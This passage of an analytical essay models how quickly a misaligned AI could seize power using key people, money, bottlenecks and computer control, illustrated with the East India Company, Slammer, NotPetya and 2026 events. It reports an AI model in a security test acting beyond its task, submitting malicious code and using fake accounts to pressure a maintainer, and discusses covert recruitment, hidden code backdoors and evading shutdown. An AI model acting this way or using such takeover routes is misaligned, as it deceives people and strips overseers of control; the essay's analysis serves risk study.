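In July 2026 an AI tried to pressure a real person into accepting malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it (AISI 2026, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*). A maintainer decides which changes go into a shared program, and so is a key person for everyone who uses it.

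The maintainer did not give in. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model answered the maintainer's warning with "I don't think your warning is fair." The institute's first report, which Willison quotes, covers 122 attempts by AI agents at two tasks between 25 and 28 July. It found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet. None of them succeeded, and the institute knew of no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned action in nine of 43 runs by Mythos 5.

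The fake accounts resemble the coup plotters' bluff that everyone else has already joined. Human conspirators usually have to find some people before they can appear to have many supporters, but an AI can invent supporters in minutes, so it may get some of the benefit of a mass following without having one. This probably works better on a volunteer who deals with strangers online than on a general who can phone the other generals to check.

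The model was trying to finish a narrow task, not to take over, and it often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulated copies and found the model's justifications for this invalid. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incident to security failures and to the model's motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for a narrow task. So a current AI will sometimes deceive and pressure a key person without being told to, but the maintainer it worked on hardest still refused.

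### The risk that someone reports it

Every person whom an AI asks for help might report it instead. Suppose that each person it approaches agrees with probability s, reports the approach with probability q, and otherwise refuses but keeps quiet. If one report is enough to end the plot, and there are plenty of people to ask, the chance of gaining k accomplices before anyone reports it is

P = (s / (s + q))^k

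Suppose one in ten people the AI approaches agrees to help and one in twenty reports it. An AI that needs five accomplices succeeds about 13% of the time. If it becomes twice as persuasive, so that one in five agrees, its chance rises to 33%. If it needs only one accomplice, its chance is 67% even if only one in ten agrees. Needing fewer people therefore greatly improves a secret plot's chance of success, even though it saves a growing movement little time.

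The formula does not include the speed of the conversations. Forethought suggests that an advanced AI could do a month's thinking in a day, or even a year's, but a faster AI would only reach its first success or its first informer sooner. To improve its odds, it would have to approach people more selectively, and learning enough about them first can take time. The formula is too strict in treating a single report as the end of a plot. The maintainer's warning did not stop Mythos 5 from arguing, and a report might not end a plot if nobody took it seriously.

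The adviser in Rushing's example avoids most of this risk because it never asks anyone to join a plot, so a politician who stops listening to an old colleague has nothing to report. This is probably the quickest way for an AI to use key people, but only an AI that leaders already consult can do it. Any other AI would have to approach strangers, as Mythos 5 did, or spend months becoming useful to someone important.

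## Whether money can replace followers

Premise 2 includes money because an AI that can't win people over might still be able to pay them. But for wealth to shorten a takeover, the AI has to use it to control what people do, and keep that control when they object.

### Three kinds of economic leverage

"Economic leverage" can mean at least three things.

- Purchasing: the AI pays for labour, computers, weapons or favours.
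- Holding a bottleneck: the AI owns something that others can't do without.
- Entrenchment: so many people use the AI that removing it would cost too much.

An AI can turn money into control if it can buy enough guards, machines and officials to make other people obey. Most of the people it hired wouldn't need to know who was paying them. But banks would hold its money, and a court could freeze the accounts. The people it hired might also take the money and do nothing, go to the police, or leave when someone else offers more.

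An AI that owned a bottleneck, such as an essential factory, could threaten to withhold its output. But ownership depends on the law. A factory belongs to its owner because the police will remove anyone else who tries to run it. An AI generally can't own property in its own name, so it would need a person or company to own the factory for it, and they might decide to keep it. A government could also nationalise the factory, and the more essential the factory was, the more reason the government would have to do so.

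An AI can become entrenched without threatening anyone. If hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on one AI system, officials who distrusted it might leave it on because turning it off would immediately harm patients and depositors. This would protect the AI from removal but wouldn't let it give orders, just as electricity companies are too important to shut down but don't govern. The protection would also fail if users could switch to a competing system, or if a government decided that the danger of leaving the AI on justified the harm of turning it off.

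### The Binance theft

A recent theft shows that a large sum can bring little political power. On about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). The theft was quick, but Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation.

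With $6.3 billion, an AI could pay 10,000 people $100,000 a year for six years. Stolen cryptocurrency is harder to spend than to take, because investigators can follow payments on public ledgers. The thieves spent days making thousands of apparently automated swaps to hide the money's origin. The FBI published a list of their addresses and asked exchanges and other firms to block payments from those addresses. The thieves converted most of the money into Ethereum, perhaps because, unlike some other coins, it has no issuer that can freeze it. They still needed someone willing to exchange it for ordinary currency.

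By early December there was no sign that the theft had given North Korea any new political power. Five weeks is a short time, but earlier thefts suggest the same. US agencies say that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funding for the country's weapons programmes (Radcliffe, 2026, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). North Korea can use the money that way because it already has an army, weapons factories and territory beyond the reach of foreign courts. An AI would have to acquire these or find a partner who had them. The sum is also small by government standards, since the United States spends about as much on its armed forces in two or three days.

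### How the East India Company came to rule

The English East India Company went much further in turning money into political power. Robins's *The Corporation That Changed the World* describes how 218 investors, who wanted pepper rather than territory, raised £68,373 for its first voyage under a royal charter granted on 31 December 1600. By 1765 the Company had the right to collect taxes in Bengal, the richest province in India, and in 1818 it defeated the Marathas, its strongest remaining Indian rivals.

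The Company made its first serious bid for political power in 1686, when its dominant director, Josiah Child, sent ten ships and six companies of infantry to force concessions from the Mughal Empire, which ruled most of India. The next year, Child wrote of founding an English dominion there "for all time to come". The war was a humiliating failure, and the emperor Aurangzeb fined the Company before restoring its trading rights.

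Aurangzeb died in 1707, and his empire broke up into provinces that often fought each other. In June 1756 the new ruler of Bengal, Siraj-ud-Daula, captured the Company's base at Calcutta. The Company sent Robert Clive to retake it, and he then plotted with Mir Jafar, a Bengali commander, and the Jagat Seths, a banking family that controlled the mint. At Plassey on 23 June 1757, about 3,000 Company troops defeated an army of perhaps 50,000, largely because of the plot. The Company made Mir Jafar ruler and received £2.5 million. Robins considers this a business deal, an extreme kind of corporate takeover.

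The rulers the Company installed, four in eight years, did not stay obedient. One, Mir Kasim, abolished customs duties for everyone, which made the Company's own exemption worthless, and the Company went to war with him. The Mughal emperor granted the Company Bengal's taxes only after it won a second major battle, at Buxar in October 1764.

| Starting point | To victory at Plassey, 1757 | To tax rights in Bengal, 1765 | To defeat of the Marathas, 1818 |
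|---|---|---|---|
| Charter, December 1600 | 156 years | 164 years | 217 years |
| Child's war, January 1686 | 71 years | 79 years | 132 years |
| Clive's expedition, October 1756 | 8 months | Almost 9 years | Almost 62 years |

The first row is a poor guide to takeover time because for 85 years the Company was not trying to rule anyone. The second row is a better guide, but the time it gives is still too long because the Company went back to trading for decades after Child's defeat.

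### What took the Company so long

Strong opponents delayed the Company more than a lack of money did. Child fought his war at the height of a boom, when the Company paid dividends of 50% in some years. In 1756, when it was larger but less profitable and had just lost Calcutta, it paid 5.8%. But Child had attacked a strong emperor, whereas Clive faced a new provincial ruler whose own commander and bankers wanted to replace him. Like the Bolsheviks, the Company succeeded only after a crisis had weakened the people in power, and a wealthy AI might also have to wait for a crisis.

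After Plassey the delay had other causes. Revenue did not jump when the Company took over Bengal's taxes, and a famine in 1770 destroyed some of the early gains. *Rethinking the Origins of British India* (Roy, 2010) puts the Company's revenue at £3 million in 1764, £8 million in 1800 and £21 million in 1853. The Company's army grew from about 3,000 at Plassey to 153,000 in 1808. Its later success was partly luck, because Bengal's fertile land yielded far more tax per square mile than the dry interior where several of the Company's rivals were based.

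Bengal's earlier rulers had the same land, so Roy also looks at how the Company collected its taxes. Indian states often paid their commanders with land or the right to collect taxes, so long wars left the state with less income. The Company instead made landlords' estates easier to sell, and auctioned the estates of those who didn't pay their taxes. It built this system between about 1770 and 1793. The reliable income let it hire regular soldiers and promise them long-term benefits, such as a half-pay pension in Madras after 22 years of service.

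An AI could avoid some of these delays. It could survey land and keep accounts far faster than eighteenth-century clerks, and it wouldn't have to wait months for instructions to arrive by ship from London. It also wouldn't share the reluctance of British politicians, who for at least thirty years after Plassey mostly condemned conquest as bad for a trading company. But it might find the pensions hard to copy. A soldier who serves 22 years for a pension has to believe his employer will still exist and pay. An AI that had to stay hidden, or couldn't sign an enforceable contract, would have trouble convincing him. Even the Company had problems with people who worked for money. In 1766 some 200 of its officers in Bengal secretly agreed to resign together after Clive cut one of their allowances.

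The Company also depended on people who chose to lend to it. It raised 90% of its war finance in India, and its debts rose from 120% of annual revenue in 1793 to more than 300% in 1809. Outlook India's *Seths Underwrote The Company Raj* gives much of the credit for its success to Indian bankers. Roy has written elsewhere that the Company came to power "because many Indians wanted it to rule India" (quoted in a review in Open Magazine). Merchants moved their capital to the Company's ports because they feared raids and the collapse of the state more than British rule. Money let the Company do without a mass movement, but it still needed allies with their own reasons to support it.

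Power based on controlling a bottleneck can be fragile. The Jagat Seths, bankers allied with the East India Company, had used their hold over credit and the mint to help bring down Siraj-ud-Daula, but their wealth did not protect them from a ruler with soldiers. Mir Kasim had them killed in 1763 for siding with the British. The Company eventually lost its power to a stronger government too. Many of its Indian soldiers rebelled in 1857, and the next year Parliament transferred its territories and armies to the Crown. The Company had at times commanded about 260,000 soldiers, but it was still a British corporation, and Parliament could abolish its powers by passing a law.

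### Whether an AI would need half of everything

Kokotajlo wrote his essay on the conquistadors partly to answer a claim he had heard from several people, including Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, who study the risks and future of AI. As he summarises it, one entity can take over the world only if it has more power than the rest of the world combined. It would have to start out as strong as a major country or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. They thought such a lead unlikely because they expected rapid AI progress to be spread across many developers. Christiano and Grace might put the claim less strictly than Kokotajlo's summary does.

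If the claim is true, we can work out how long growth alone would take. Let s be the share of the world's resources that the AI starts with. Suppose that the ratio of AI-held resources to all other resources multiplies by m each year. The AI reaches half when that ratio reaches 1, which takes

t = ln((1 − s)/s) / ln(m)

years. An AI that starts with 0.01% needs 8.4 years if m is 3, and 4 years if m is 10. The world's households own very roughly $500 trillion, so 0.01% would be about $50 billion. The Binance haul would be closer to 0.001%, and starting from there would add only 2.1 years at the slower rate and one year at the faster one. The rate of growth matters much more than the size of the first fortune.

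Both rates are extremely fast. By Roy's estimates, the ratio of the Company's revenue to that of all the other Indian states grew by 2% to 3% a year between 1800 and 1853. At that pace, growing from 0.01% to half would take more than three centuries. An AI whose share tripled every year would also become very conspicuous, because it would spend the last 4.2 of its 8.4 years with more than 1% of the world's resources, or about $5 trillion. Throughout that time, people would have to keep trading with it and governments would have to not seize its property.

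But the same estimates are evidence against the claim that an entity needs half. In 1800 the Company had between 28% and 36% of all state revenue in India, and within two decades it had beaten its main rivals. It succeeded because they rarely fought it together, so it only needed to be stronger than one of them at a time. Revenue understates its strength, though, because the British navy and government also supported it. An AI facing divided governments might likewise need much less than half, but it would lose that advantage if they united against it.

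Controlling a bottleneck could reduce the required share much further. If one part makes up 1% of the cost of a car but no car will run without it, the only supplier of that part can stop the whole industry while owning about 1% of it. An AI that needed 1% of the world's resources instead of half could grow to that share from 0.01% in 4.2 years at the slower rate and 2 years at the faster one. If it could buy or steal the bottleneck directly, it might not need to grow at all.

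The supplier's power lasts only until someone builds another factory or seizes the existing one. Building another might take three years, but the police could seize the existing one the same day. An owner of half the world's resources, including half its weapons, would be far harder to expropriate. Controlling a bottleneck is therefore a way to gain leverage with few resources, but that leverage is hard to keep unless the AI can defend the bottleneck or is the only one that knows how to operate it.

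### How much businesses depend on AI

AI systems are gaining entrenchment faster than any other kind of leverage, because businesses are adopting them for ordinary reasons. The US Census Bureau found that 24.6% of businesses were using AI in late September and early October 2026, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026). Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) charts the bureau's figures by firm size and shows a higher rate among large firms, at 40.7% for those with at least 250 employees.

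Other measures are higher because they count different businesses. Benaich (2026) compares them in *AI adoption in 2026*. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its sample paid for AI in September. Nearly nine in ten respondents to a survey by the consultancy McKinsey said their organisation used AI regularly, but more than a third of them worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue.

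These figures don't measure how hard it would be to stop using AI. The best evidence on that is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. These firms could presumably give AI up without much difficulty. The study dates from early 2026, and dependence has probably grown since, especially in software companies.

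Adoption figures also combine the products of competing developers. If one company's model turned out to be misaligned, many customers could switch to another. That would be much harder if the competing models had the same fault or cooperated with each other.

### Losing influence without a seizure

Dependence might become dangerous even if no AI ever tried to take power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence through competition alone. Firms that let AI make decisions would outperform firms that insisted on human oversight. Workers and employers would stop investing in skills they expected machines to replace. Governments now respond to citizens partly because they need citizens' taxes and cooperation, and a government funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens less. Each change would make the others harder to resist,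 because companies enriched by AI could use the money to influence politics.

In the milder version of this future, people stay prosperous but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In the more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until some can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that some AI systems might effectively own themselves, which would remove one legal obstacle to an AI holding a bottleneck.

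*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption may not hold, because people who were losing their incomes but could still vote might demand limits on AI, and a serious economic disruption could cut off the investment that pays for AI development.

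Takeover time doesn't apply to gradual disempowerment, because no AI takes a first deliberate step. The process would probably be slow, since it depends on how quickly firms and governments change the way they work. But it could make a later takeover much faster. A misaligned AI that acted near the end of the process would already manage much of the world's money and run systems too important to switch off. An AI that acted today would have to gain most of that control itself, while owners, banks and governments could still refuse to cooperate.

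## Whether control of computer systems can replace followers

An AI that controlled enough machines might not need followers or employees, because a computer carries out any instruction that reaches it in the right form, while a soldier or a banker can refuse an order because of who gives it. This claim is the last part of Premise 2, and it depends on how much the machines can do without people and whether people could regain control of them.

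### Access, control and retention

An intruder in a power company's network has access if it can read files and run programs there. It has control if it can also open and close the switches that supply a city, and retention if it can still work those switches after the company has noticed and tried to stop it. An AI takeover requires retention, because people must be unable to reverse the takeover.

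An intruder can gain access to many systems within minutes if they share the same weakness. Taking control usually takes longer because the intruder has to learn how a particular system works. Whether the intruder keeps control depends on what people do next, such as changing passwords, restoring backups, cutting the power or managing without the system.

How quickly an intruder gains access to machines is a poor guide to how long it will keep them, as an invented example shows. Suppose people discover an intrusion, stop it from spreading, and then clean a tenth of the remaining infected machines each day. An intruder that held 10,000 machines would have fewer than 100 left after 44 days. One that had spread to ten times as many machines before anyone noticed would fall below 100 after 66 days, so its extra speed would gain it about three weeks. It would gain much more if the defenders were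 so short of staff that they could clean only a fixed number of machines a day.

### The Slammer worm

The fastest well-measured case is Slammer, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that began to spread on 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected computers at first doubled every 8.5 seconds. Growing from one computer to 75,000 at that rate would take less than two and a half minutes, compared with two years and eight months at the rate the Bolsheviks grew in 1917.

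Slammer slowed as it clogged the networks it travelled on, but still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore, Paxson and colleagues counted at least 75,000 infected machines in a fuller study, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003). Airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed, and an emergency call centre in Washington state lost its data-entry terminals. Many network operators were blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but came too late to prevent infections.

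Slammer carried no instructions to steal or destroy anything, and its harm came from the traffic it generated. Nobody identified its author, who gained no lasting power from it as far as anyone knows. But the author may not have wanted any, so Slammer isn't evidence of how much power a determined attacker could have kept. Moore and colleagues note that a worm that stopped sending traffic after ten minutes might have taken hours or days to identify, and that many of the infected machines might never have been found. An AI could keep access this way for as long as it did nothing noticeable with that access.

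An AI could not spread like the Slammer worm, which was only 376 bytes long. A model with a trillion parameters is roughly a trillion bytes, which would take more than two hours to copy over a fast office connection. It also needs expensive chips that most computers don't have. The AI could instead stay where it was and send instructions to a small program on many machines. People could then stop it by finding and shutting down the few places where the AI itself was running.

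### NotPetya and the recovery from it

NotPetya did far more damage. Russian military intelligence released it against Ukraine on 27 June 2017, and it destroyed the data on the computers it reached. Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* reports an expert's estimate that it disabled about 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It also spread to organisations in 65 countries, including Russia's state oil company. A book review in the national security publication Lawfare puts the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

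*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) lists the reported costs of eight large companies outside Ukraine. The drug company Merck lost about $670 million and temporarily could not fill some vaccine orders. FedEx lost $400 million, and its European delivery business was still doing some work by hand six weeks later. The shipping company Maersk lost about $300 million and reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. Rebuilding all of Maersk's technology took longer, five weeks, according to *Delivering sustainable transformation*, an account by Deloitte, which helped with the work.

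Maersk kept operating in the meantime. Its volume fell by only 20%, and its staff handled the rest manually, using paper documents at its terminals in New York and New Jersey. Crosignani and colleagues estimate that customers of the eight companies lost $7.3 billion in profits, four times what the companies themselves lost, and that the losses fell mainly on customers with few alternative suppliers. Many customers then reduced their dependence on the affected companies by finding new suppliers or dropping the ones that NotPetya had hit.

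Russia gained little from all this. Maschmeyer estimates that NotPetya reduced Ukraine's 2017 GDP by about 0.5%, which he counts as a shift in the balance of power. But Ukraine kept moving closer to the European Union, and the United States imposed sanctions and later indicted six Russian officers. Nobody can govern through computers whose data they have destroyed, so NotPetya was not a failed attempt to govern Ukraine that way. An AI that had some other way to take power could still use a destructive attack to disable its opponents' communications for the few days it needed.

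### Speed at the expense of control

Maschmeyer, a security researcher at ETH Zürich, explains such results by what he calls a trilemma. Hackers want to act fast, have a large effect and control the result, but he argues that they can maximise at most two of the three. They work in secret through other people's systems. Working faster leaves less time to learn how the target works, reaching more machines makes discovery more likely, and controlling the effects takes preparation. He argues that discovery usually ends the operation, because the victim can remove the intruder's program and repair the weakness.

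His evidence comes from Russian operations against Ukraine, including three by the same group of hackers.

| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kyiv power grid, December 2016 | 31 months | A power cut of 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | 6 months | About 500,000 computers disabled in Ukraine, and victims in dozens of other countries |
| BadRabbit, October 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets, most of them in Russia |

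BadRabbit reused much of NotPetya's code, but the hackers tried to limit its spread. BadRabbit took them twice as long as NotPetya and achieved almost nothing. The attack on Kyiv cut off enough electricity for about 600,000 Ukrainian homes shortly before midnight. The grid operator had been through a similar attack a year earlier, so its staff quickly switched to manual control and restored all the power. The hackers had also designed the attack to damage equipment permanently, but that part failed because they made a mistake.

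A capable AI might not make that mistake, and it might prepare in weeks what took people 31 months. The case is therefore better evidence about the defenders, who could run a substation without its computers, than about the limits of attackers. Healey (2022) disputed Maschmeyer's conclusion that cyber operations have limited use, arguing that it did not account for several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that cyber operations tend to become less effective the more important and urgent the goal is. Taking power is about as important as a goal can be, but for an AI it need not be urgent. An AI that expected to survive for years could prepare slowly to gain more control, and those years would count as part of the takeover's length.

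The trilemma applies much less to an AI that a company has installed to run its systems. Such an AI already has access to them and knows how they work, so it has to hide only its intentions.

### AI-assisted attacks in 2026

People already use AI agents to break into computer systems. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), covers such attacks since September 2026. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency has seen "a marked rise" in them. The agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But none of the weaknesses they exploit is new, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen.

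The agents are also easy to detect because they generate so much activity, though the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. This fits Maschmeyer's theory, since the attackers have gained speed and lost secrecy. These observations may not apply to the most capable AI systems, however. The title of a later NCSC post on frontier models, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), suggests that their capabilities have grown substantially. The agency's chief expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026).

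American agencies describe a similar trend. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI warned on 5 December that largely automated campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells US agencies to use that term for AI, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI did not name any victims or culprits.

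Some intrusions took less than three hours from the first targeting to privileged access, according to a November FBI notice reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026). The developer of the tool used in them withdrew it from public view in October, but others had already copied it and attackers kept using it. An AI whose copies had spread the same way would be hard to eliminate, even if people could remove it from any particular machine.

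The FBI advises organisations to let their systems isolate infected machines and cancel stolen passwords automatically, because staff can't react fast enough. It also advises having people review these actions afterwards. Automating these responses should make it harder for intruders to stay, but it would also give software the power to lock people out, which would be dangerous if the software were a misaligned AI.

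### What software can run without people

Software can already shut down far more operations than it can run. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and led airlines to cancel thousands of flights. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but many of the machines stayed down until someone repaired them by hand. CrowdStrike could reach all these machines at once because its customers had agreed to receive its updates, but it could not have used that access to fly the planes.

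Armed forces rely on software to relay orders, organise supplies and guide weapons. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used enormous numbers of drones. Some can finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot, but soldiers still have to arm, charge and launch them. An AI that took over an army's networks could ground its aircraft or send false orders, but the orders would work only if soldiers believed them. If officers called to check the orders, the AI would also have to block the calls or imitate the people they were calling.

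Operators run power grids from control rooms, but crews can still work many of the switches by hand, as they did in Kyiv. A grid with fewer crews, or crews who had never practised, would probably take longer to recover. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has had production lines that can run for weeks without staff, but such lines are unusual, and people still deliver the materials and repair the machines. The world has more than four million industrial robots, but most do a single task in one place and could not defend a building or fix a power line.

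Government offices are probably the easiest to run through software, because much of their work is keeping records and making payments. Estonia offers almost all its public services online. When researchers found a security flaw in its identity cards, the government suspended the digital functions of about 760,000 cards in November 2017 until their owners updated them. Even a highly digital state could turn off part of its system when it had to. An AI could change a house's listed owner in the land register, but it would need police officers to evict the old owner.

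### Whether people could still switch it off

The best reason to expect this to change is that manual control depends on people who know how to use it. If a company runs for ten years without needing its field crews, it will probably stop employing them. Robots could eventually take over the repairs and deliveries, and automated weapons could guard the buildings. An AI that controlled the robots and weapons could run a power station and keep people away from it, whereas today an AI could at most shut the station down.

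AI-written code could also make break-ins unnecessary. If AI systems write most of the code in banks, factories and ministries, a misaligned one could leave itself a way in while doing its normal work. The same hidden flaw might then exist in a system, its backup and the program that checks both. The AI would have to get such flaws past reviewers, including other AI systems, in many organisations before anyone found one.

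On the other side, every computer needs electricity, and the large data centres that run advanced AI also need cooling, replacement parts and network cables. All of these are in places people can reach. Engineers don't have to understand what an AI is doing to cut its power, just as Maersk's dockworkers didn't need to understand NotPetya to load a ship. An AI would need robots or human guards to stop someone from opening a circuit breaker, so control of computers does not yet remove the need for people.

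This argument depends on people knowing what to switch off and being willing to do it. Turning off one data centre is easy, but turning off every computer that might hold a copy would be much harder because so many services depend on those computers. If the copies were in several countries, governments would also have to act together. NotPetya gives a rough idea of the cost of a limited shutdown. Ukraine lost hundreds of thousands of computers at once and about half a percent of a year's output, which is a small loss compared with permanently losing control. A general shutdown lasting months would cost vastly more.

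At present, the argument that people could switch the computers off is stronger, because robots can't yet do most of the physical work that computers depend on. Premise 2 is therefore only partly right about computer systems. An AI could get into many of them quickly without any followers, but it could not keep control of them against determined opposition unless people helped it or failed to act. Gradual disempowerment could change that, because each organisation that gives up its manual backup to save money makes it easier for an AI to keep control.

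### Cyberattacks as a reference class

Governments and security companies have recorded thousands of cyberattacks for reasons unrelated to AI takeover. The records omit many failed attacks, because defenders block them automatically without recording them. They also omit undiscovered intrusions, which may have lasted the longest. A forecaster who used only known cases could therefore overestimate how often attacks succeed and underestimate how long an intruder can stay.

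The larger problem is that most attackers want only money, secrets or disruption, and can leave once they have it. Past attacks therefore provide useful figures for access, which can take minutes or hours, and for recovery, which took some large companies weeks. They provide no figure for how long it takes to make recovery impossible, which could be the step that limits the speed of a takeover by an AI that relied on computer systems.

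Operations that states carry out for political ends are a closer match. Maschmeyer studied five major ones against Ukraine, and none gave Russia lasting control of the country's institutions. Even if all five had been attempts to gain such control, five failures would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. All five operations also involved the same two countries, and Ukraine's engineers had learned from the first attack on their power grid by the time of the second.

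## Steps that could stay slow without a mass following

Replacing followers with key people, money or access to computers shortens a takeover only if no other step takes as long as recruiting followers. Premise 3 is that no other step does, but five might: reaching a strong position, waiting for a crisis, getting past human resistance, building physical equipment, and consolidating control. People who expect an AI to get through these quickly usually point out that it can think faster than a person and run many copies of itself. How much that helps depends on how much of each step consists of thinking.

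### How much time faster thinking saves

Suppose an AI can do a share p of the work in some process k times as fast as people can, while the rest takes as long as before. The whole process then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Under Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors, the steps that can't be sped up limit the total gain. Suppose a process takes people ten years, and an AI can do some of the steps 100 times faster but the rest only at human speed. If the faster steps account for 90% of the original time, the AI needs about 13 months. If they account for half, it needs about five years. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of a seizure of power an AI could speed up.

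Even infinitely fast thinking would cut the 13 months only to 12, but raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut them to less than two and a half. A fast AI therefore gains much more from finding a way around the work it can't speed up than from thinking even faster.

The formula assumes that the AI takes the same steps as people, one after another. It might take several at once or choose a route that avoids the slowest, as Cortés did when he allied with Tlaxcala instead of recruiting an army man by man. People who resist can also force it to take extra steps.

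### Reaching a strong position

Nasser served in the army for eleven years before he helped found the Free Officers. A human career takes that long partly because one person can hold only one post at a time. Copies of an AI can work in thousands of offices at once, and good work for one customer makes the next more willing to trust the AI. Many copies would therefore make this step much shorter.

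Faster thinking would help less with gaining trust. An AI adviser that predicts next year's tax revenue can't be proved right until next year, however quickly it made the prediction. AI has gained trust fastest in work that gives quicker feedback. A programmer can test code within minutes, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. A misaligned AI inside such a company would already be in a strong position when its takeover began.

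### Waiting for a crisis

The Bolsheviks spent most of their rise waiting for a crisis, and more thinking would not have made the First World War begin sooner. An AI could try to cause a crisis instead. It might not need to, since *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* predicts that AI will strain societies about as badly as the upheavals of the early twentieth century did, for example by putting many people out of work.

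Many copies would help an AI find a crisis that already exists, because it could prepare in fifty countries while a human revolutionary usually has one to work in. Plotters have attempted about six coups a year since 1950, so some government is probably vulnerable at any time. But coups mostly topple the governments of poorer states, which don't have the largest armies or the data centres that run advanced AI. Taking over one of these states would give the AI territory and a police force, and still leave it far from controlling the world.

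A war or depression that weakened governments in the countries that matter most to the AI could also hurt the AI by cutting off its electricity and its supply of new chips.

### Whether society would react in time

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of an argument between its author and a friend. The friend held that the market for power is mostly efficient. If there were an easy route to power, ambitious people would already have taken it or their opponents would have closed it, just as traders in an efficient financial market have already bought anything obviously underpriced. The friend added that a hacker can take control of a computer suddenly, but when a society is attacked, people notice strange events, adapt to them and push back.

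The author answered that dictators had managed it, so a superintelligent AI could too. It could back many human proxies and give more support to the ones who made progress. The essay also considers two replies the friend might make. The first is that dictators never fully took over, because other people still constrained them. The author thinks they had enough power, since Stalin could have an atomic bomb built, and an AI with that much power could order the machinery it needed to stop depending on people. The second is that dictators were lucky. The author points out that open, large-scale ambition is rare in general but much less rare among dictators, so it must have contributed to their success.

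That last argument is sound within limits, but the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. The dictators show that the market for power isn't perfectly efficient, but they provide little evidence about speed. The case for a quick takeover depends on the idea of many proxies.

If each proxy has a 2% chance of taking power in any given year, an AI with one proxy would wait fifty years on average. With 25 proxies whose chances are independent, it would wait about two and a half years for the first success. Having many copies saves more time on this step than on any of the other four. But if each proxy also has a 1% chance each year of exposing the whole scheme, success comes before exposure about two times in three, whether the AI has one proxy or 25.

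Two readers of the essay disagreed about what happens when everyone has a persuasive AI. One expected more people to compete for power, which would spread it more evenly. The other thought the few who own the expensive machines could use them to concentrate power. If the first reader is right, an AI's proxies would face opponents who also have AI help, and the 2% would be too high.

Events in 2026 give some idea of how quickly people react. In June, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, according to *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026). Binder mentions that export controls on one of them, Claude Fable 5, came only days after its release. In September, the head of Anthropic asked the industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

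Agreeing that AI development should slow down is easier than slowing it down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, says that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. One government can act against a single product within days, at least when the company that makes it obeys, but many governments would first need to develop the tools for a joint response. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that very rapid AI progress will leave no time for long deliberation or for the slow trial and error through which institutions normally learn.

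Human reaction differs from the other four steps because the AI doesn't have to complete it, only finish before it or survive it. Faster thinking lets an AI do more before people respond, and slow institutions make a takeover quicker. They delay it only if the AI decides to avoid notice, and then the delay can be long. For example, an AI might spend three years moving carefully so that nobody raises the alarm, even if no reaction ever comes.

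### Building the machines

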